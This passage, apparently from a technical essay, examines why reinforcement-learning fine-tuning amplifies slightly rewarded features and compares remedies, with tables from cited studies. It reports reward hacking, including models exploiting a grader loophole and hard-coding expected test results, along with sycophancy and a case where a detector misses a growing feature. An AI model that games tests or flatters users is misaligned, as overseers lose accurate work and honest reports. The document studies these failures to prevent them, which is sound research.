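The length of a training run can change which features appear to grow most. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. They examined 13 checkpoints using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many components that people can interpret individually. Training mostly strengthened components for formatting, such as step breaks, mathematical delimiters and arithmetic operators, and weakened some components for the objects and units in the problems. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly.

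The researchers then added the strengthened components directly to the original model's activations, without any further training:

| | Original model | After GRPO | Components added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the required wrapper | 9.2% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Correct and in the wrapper | 5.0% | 17.5% | 19.2% |

Accuracy changed much less when measured without regard to the wrapper, so most of the early gain came from putting answers in a form the grader could read. If a correct answer without the wrapper earned nothing during training, then the wrapper made a large difference to reward, and it spread roughly in proportion to that difference. Over 2,000 further steps, accuracy without regard to format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Comparing one method after 50 steps with another after 2,000 could therefore make a difference in training time look like a difference in what the methods favor.

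The mix of training problems can also determine how common a feature becomes. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order and suits problems that ask for the result, while backward reasoning undoes them and suits problems that ask for the starting number. After SFT, the model chose between the two at random and solved about 80% of the puzzles. During GRPO, it learned to use the method that suited each problem, and its accuracy rose to at least 95% even on harder puzzles.

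When 50%, 75% or 90% of the training problems asked for the result, the share of forward reasoning during training ended close to the same percentage. The odds of forward reasoning thus stayed even in the 50% run and rose about ninefold in the 90% run, although the algorithm and reward rule were the same. Accuracy was nearly perfect with all three mixes, so the three models would probably use forward reasoning about equally often on the same test problems. Counting forward reasoning in each run's own training answers would have made the model from the 90% run look much more prone to amplification than the others.

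## What happens when a suspected cause is removed?

Changing one suspected cause and leaving the rest of training alone is a sharper test than comparing whole methods, such as PPO and best-of-N, which differ in many ways at once. OpenAI's goblin fixes don't isolate a cause, because the company applied several together. The experiments below come closer, but most measure the variety or accuracy of answers rather than how often a slightly rewarded feature appears.

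### Taking the feature out of the reward

If a reward gap causes amplification, subtracting the right amount from the reward should stop it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such correction for sycophancy, a penalty λ on every answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Let m₁ and m₀ again be the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers with and without the feature. With the penalty, the exponential tilt gives

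new odds = old odds × exp(−λ/β) × m₁/m₀.

The odds stay the same if λ = β ln(m₁/m₀). If m₁ is smaller than m₀, the feature would not have spread anyway, so λ is zero. The corrected policy is the closest in KL to the ordinary optimum among policies that agree no more often than the reference policy. It changes only the balance between agreeing and correcting answers, so it keeps any improvements RLHF makes within each group.

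In the 60:40 example, λ is 0.405, which equals the reward gap. If answers with the feature are also better in other ways, λ must be larger to cancel that advantage too.

The penalty requires a detector, such as a language model judge or a classifier that reads the policy's activations. Suppose the detector always misses the same fifth of the answers with the 60:40 feature. At β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.405 cancels the feature's advantage in the answers the detector catches, but the odds of the missed answers still grow 58-fold relative to answers without the feature. The feature rises from 5% to 39% of answers while the share the detector flags falls from 4% to 2.6%, so a developer who trusted the detector would think the penalty had worked.

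Shapira and colleagues present the correction as theory. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward lowered sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty works but weak evidence about the cause of sycophancy, because a large enough penalty would reduce agreement whatever caused it.

Wang and colleagues changed the reward model's training data instead. For each of 74,508 preference pairs, they estimated how giving the pair more weight would change the model's errors on a benchmark that varies length and formatting. To do this, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model and checked whether the versions that fit the pair better also did better on the benchmark. They then retrained the model with weights calculated to make it rely less on style. About 5% of the weights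 were negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs.

| Comparison | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has the richer style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Incorrect answer has the richer style | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The difference between the first and last rows shrank from 45 points to 17. But the middle row hardly changed, so the model became less biased without getting better at recognizing correct answers. Its accuracy on a separate benchmark fell slightly, from 77.4% to 76.0%.

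There was also a side effect: accuracy on sensitive prompts that a model should answer fell from 96.3% to 52.2% when the correct answer had the richer style. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Those pairs probably taught the model both that longer answers are better and that needless refusals are bad. A simpler method, weighting pairs by length alone, overcorrected and reduced performance on the separate benchmark much more.

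These results show that the style bias depends on identifiable training data, but they cover only the reward model's judgments, not the answers of a policy trained with it. Both remedies also work only for a feature that someone already suspects. One requires a detector for the feature and the other requires a benchmark that exposes the bias, and few developers would have built either for a feature such as goblins.

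### Changing which policy is optimal

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the reward model and change the target that it defines. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), starts with a threshold above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers, it picks the one that the reference policy is most likely to write, called the anchor z. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards, and every good answer y gets

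new reward = r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

In the exponential tilt, the last term divides the answer's probability by π_ref(y), which cancels the π_ref(y) already there. So all good answers have the same target probability, however likely they were before training. Preference matching also changes the target, but it keeps differences in reward, while MARA ignores them above the threshold.

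In one test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2 and gave both answers the same reward. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run settled on a single number, usually 1, which the model had favored from the start. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and were just as accurate.

The experiment can't separate two explanations for the collapse, the old target and the sampling cycle. At the ordinary optimum, the two numbers would have kept their starting ratio, so the sampling cycle must have contributed unless the untrained model almost never wrote 2. MARA replaces the old target, but it also counteracts the cycle. After subtracting the KL penalty, a good answer's net score is r(z) + β log π_ref(z) − β log π(y), which rises as the answer becomes rarer.

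The results were weaker for open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a reward model, adding MARA to RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. A measure of variety in wording rose from 0.514 with RLOO alone to 0.543 with MARA. The average score from a second reward model, not used in training, also rose, from 1.28 to 1.45. But variety in meaning was 0.186 with MARA and 0.192 without it, both below the original model's 0.220.

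MARA also would not keep a rare feature rare. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and the reference policy gives the one with the feature 5% of the time. MARA's target is an even split, so the feature rises to 50% even if the feature itself earns no reward.

### Removing the advantage of being common

In the sampling cycle, a common answer gains more than a rare one with the same reward because it appears in more rollouts. *Inverse probability scaling*, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides each outcome's reward by its frequency in the group. A common outcome still appears more often, but it earns less each time. In the idealized theory, training can then settle at

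pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ r.

Two outcomes with rewards of 0.90 and 0.91 would have probabilities of 49.7% and 50.3%, so a small difference in reward stays small.

The test used puzzles with a known set of valid answers, such as all the causal graphs that fit some experimental results. The rewards, number of samples and KL penalty were the same as for ordinary GRPO.

| Task | Valid answers found with GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
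|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Genetic interaction rules | 10% | 61% |

This is the most direct evidence that the sampling cycle causes collapse, because the researchers changed only how an outcome's frequency affects its update. The gain depends on estimating that frequency well. On causal graphs, groups of four rollouts recovered 18% of the valid answers, barely more than GRPO did.

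The method would be difficult to apply to ordinary chat. Eight long answers to a question are normally all different, so each has a frequency of one eighth. Scaling then multiplies every reward by eight, and GRPO cancels the change when it divides by the standard deviation. Developers would first have to decide which answers count as the same outcome. They would also have to choose a zero point for the reward, because that choice affects the split. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rewards of 0.9 and 1.0 express the same preference as rewards of 0.1 and 0.2, but the formula gives a 47:53 split for the first pair and 33:67 for the second.

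Lochab and colleagues apply a similar idea only to correct answers. Their uniform-correct objective is

log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q),

where Z is the total probability of a correct answer, q is the policy's distribution among correct answers, u is the uniform distribution over them, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the method leaves the total advantage of the correct rollouts unchanged but gives more of it to the unlikely ones. If one of two correct rollouts is four times as likely as the other and τ is 0.5, the likelier one gets 35% of that total and the other gets 65%.

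They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems, with no KL penalty, and compared their objective with GRPO and several alternatives. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K samples is correct. The last column shows how varied the correct solutions were, again measured by their share of unique mathematical expressions.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Unique expressions |
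|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.1% | 74.3% | 0.182 |
| Entropy bonus in the objective | 40.3% | 75.2% | 0.154 |
| Entropy bonus in the advantage | 39.5% | 77.0% | 0.181 |
| Covariance-based KL penalty | 40.5% | 75.3% | 0.174 |
| Uniform-correct objective | 40.4% | 78.3% | 0.215 |

The first two columns are averages over the three models and five benchmarks. The uniform-correct objective had the highest Pass@64 and the most varied solutions. It lowered single-attempt accuracy mainly in the smallest model, whose Pass@1 fell by two points. The largest gain in Pass@64 for any model on any benchmark was 13 points on the 2024 AIME competition, which has only 30 problems, so the gain is four more problems solved.

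### Raising entropy directly

If low token entropy caused the loss of variety, raising it should bring variety back. One of the entropy bonuses in the table rewards uncertainty through the objective, and the other adds to the advantage of tokens where the model is uncertain. The covariance-based method, from Cui and colleagues, uses the formula in which entropy falls when training favors already likely tokens. It applies a KL penalty to the tokens that contribute most to the fall. A variant clips these tokens' updates instead, but Lochab and colleagues tested only the penalty.

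All three methods raised average Pass@64, but none produced more varied correct solutions than GRPO. A model can solve more problems at least once without finding more ways to solve each one.

Part of the difficulty is that an entropy bonus also rewards variety among wrong answers. If correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and the bonus has weight τ, then at the optimum

odds of a correct answer = (number of correct answers / number of wrong answers) × exp(1/τ).

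With three correct answers and 97 wrong ones, a weight of 0.2 leaves 18% of the probability on wrong answers. Among long texts, wrong answers outnumber correct ones enormously. If the ratio were e²⁰⁰ to one, τ would have to be below 0.005 for the model to be right even half the time, and a bonus that small does little to counter the sampling cycle. (Lochab and colleagues state a theorem that a small enough weight removes wrong answers completely, but by this formula they keep some probability at any positive weight.)

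At that optimum, all correct answers are equally likely, so the entropy bonus already favors an even spread across them. Because variety did not recover in practice, low token entropy looks more like a symptom of the concentration than its main cause.

### Keeping a habit in its context

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the default persona carries habits from one system prompt to another. Using *persona-preserving regularization*, they trained the model as usual under one system prompt but added a KL penalty to keep its answers without a system prompt close to those of the original model.

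They applied it to the programming task whose grader had a loophole. For comparison, they tried an ordinary KL penalty and *inoculation prompting*, in which the system prompt asks for the unwanted behavior during training so that the model associates the behavior with that request. The table covers four system prompts used at test time.

| Training | Answers exploiting the loophole | Average accuracy |
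|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| GRPO | 42–55% | 44.0% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 40.3% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 39.1% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularization | 0–0.2% | 44.2% |

The ordinary penalty stopped the exploit but also prevented most of the improvement in accuracy. Persona-preserving regularization kept the improvement, although accuracy varied by several points between runs. Unlike correcting the reward, it did not require the researchers to know about the exploit in advance.

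The exploit also disappeared under the training prompt, even though the new penalty did not apply there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that discouraging the exploit in the default persona made the model less likely to find it during training, so the reward had nothing to reinforce. That explanation requires the two contexts to share parameters, which supports their account of transfer.

In supervised fine-tuning, where examples taught the habit directly, the penalty mostly stopped the habit from spreading to other prompts but did not remove it. Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Under that prompt, it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers without the penalty and 61.0% with it. Under other prompts, the penalty reduced the rate from 39.4% to 4.5%.

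A KL penalty restrains a small feature much less than a large one. If the share of default answers mentioning goblins rose from 0.1% to 1%, the divergence would be 0.014 nats. At the weight of 0.05 that Zhao and colleagues used in reinforcement learning, the penalty would be 0.0007. Even this might be enough to restrain the word in a context where it earns no reward, but their experiments do not test such a case.

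Inoculation prompting has had better results in supervised fine-tuning. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) compared ordinary English labels with a new token that they taught the model to associate with the trait. They removed the token before deployment so that users could not type it. Qwen3.6-27B wrote code that just hard-coded the expected test results in 96% of its solutions after training without a label, compared with about 5% after training with an English label and 4% with the new token. Part of the improvement may come from clean examples, which they added only to the runs with labels.

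The new token did not work well for sycophancy. Qwen agreed with users' wrong answers 30% of the time after training without a label, 18% with the English label and 27% with the new token. In another model, OLMo, neither label reduced agreement, and harassment was more common with either label than without one.

Where the token worked, it hid the trait without deleting it, and the trait returned when Africa and Holmes put the token back into a deployed model. Training can therefore make a trait depend on context, but the content of the label may explain only part of this. Africa and Holmes cite Riché and Warncke, who attribute some of the benefit of inoculation to training under a fixed prompt, regardless of its content.

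### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt but leaves the reward and the model the same. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared this with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for five answers without probabilities. The table gives diversity of meaning on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over several models.

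| Task | One answer at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list with probabilities raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but a plain list accounts for 59–89% of the gain. When a model writes a list, its earlier items are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Both kinds of list lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

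Zhang, Yu and colleagues also followed the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model through training. The base model scored 45.4 for diversity on poems. When asked for one poem at a time, the model scored 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, or 24% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the DPO model kept 67% of the base model's diversity. The DPO model could therefore still produce much of the variety that DPO seemed to have removed.

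The variety gained by asking for a list rules out the idea that tuning had erased most of the alternatives. It does not confirm typicality bias, the explanation that led Zhang, Yu and colleagues to the method, because asking for a list would help regardless of why one answer had become dominant. More variety in meaning also doesn't guarantee fewer stock phrases, since five different jokes could all contain the same word.

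### Why several remedies can work

If two causes multiply a feature's odds, removing either one can appear to solve most of the problem. Suppose the reward gap and the training dynamics each raise the odds tenfold. Together they take a feature from 1% to 50% of answers. With only one of them, the feature reaches 9%, so removing either seems to prevent 83% of the rise. A researcher who tested just one would probably conclude that it was the main cause.

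Inverse probability scaling restored variety without new preference data, and persona-preserving regularization stopped an exploit without repairing the grader. Under repeated DPO, restarting from the initial model mostly stopped traits from growing, even though the labels still favored them. Each result shows either that the suspected cause contributed or that the remedy can offset the causes that did, but not how much the other causes matter.

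In the 1-or-2 task and the mathematics runs, all correct answers earned the same reward, so a reward gap between them cannot have caused the concentration. Lochab and colleagues used no KL penalty, so their objective's gains did not come from correcting a problem with that penalty. The sampling cycle favors answers that are already common, so it cannot by itself explain why a rare word such as "goblin" would spread, whereas a reward gap can.
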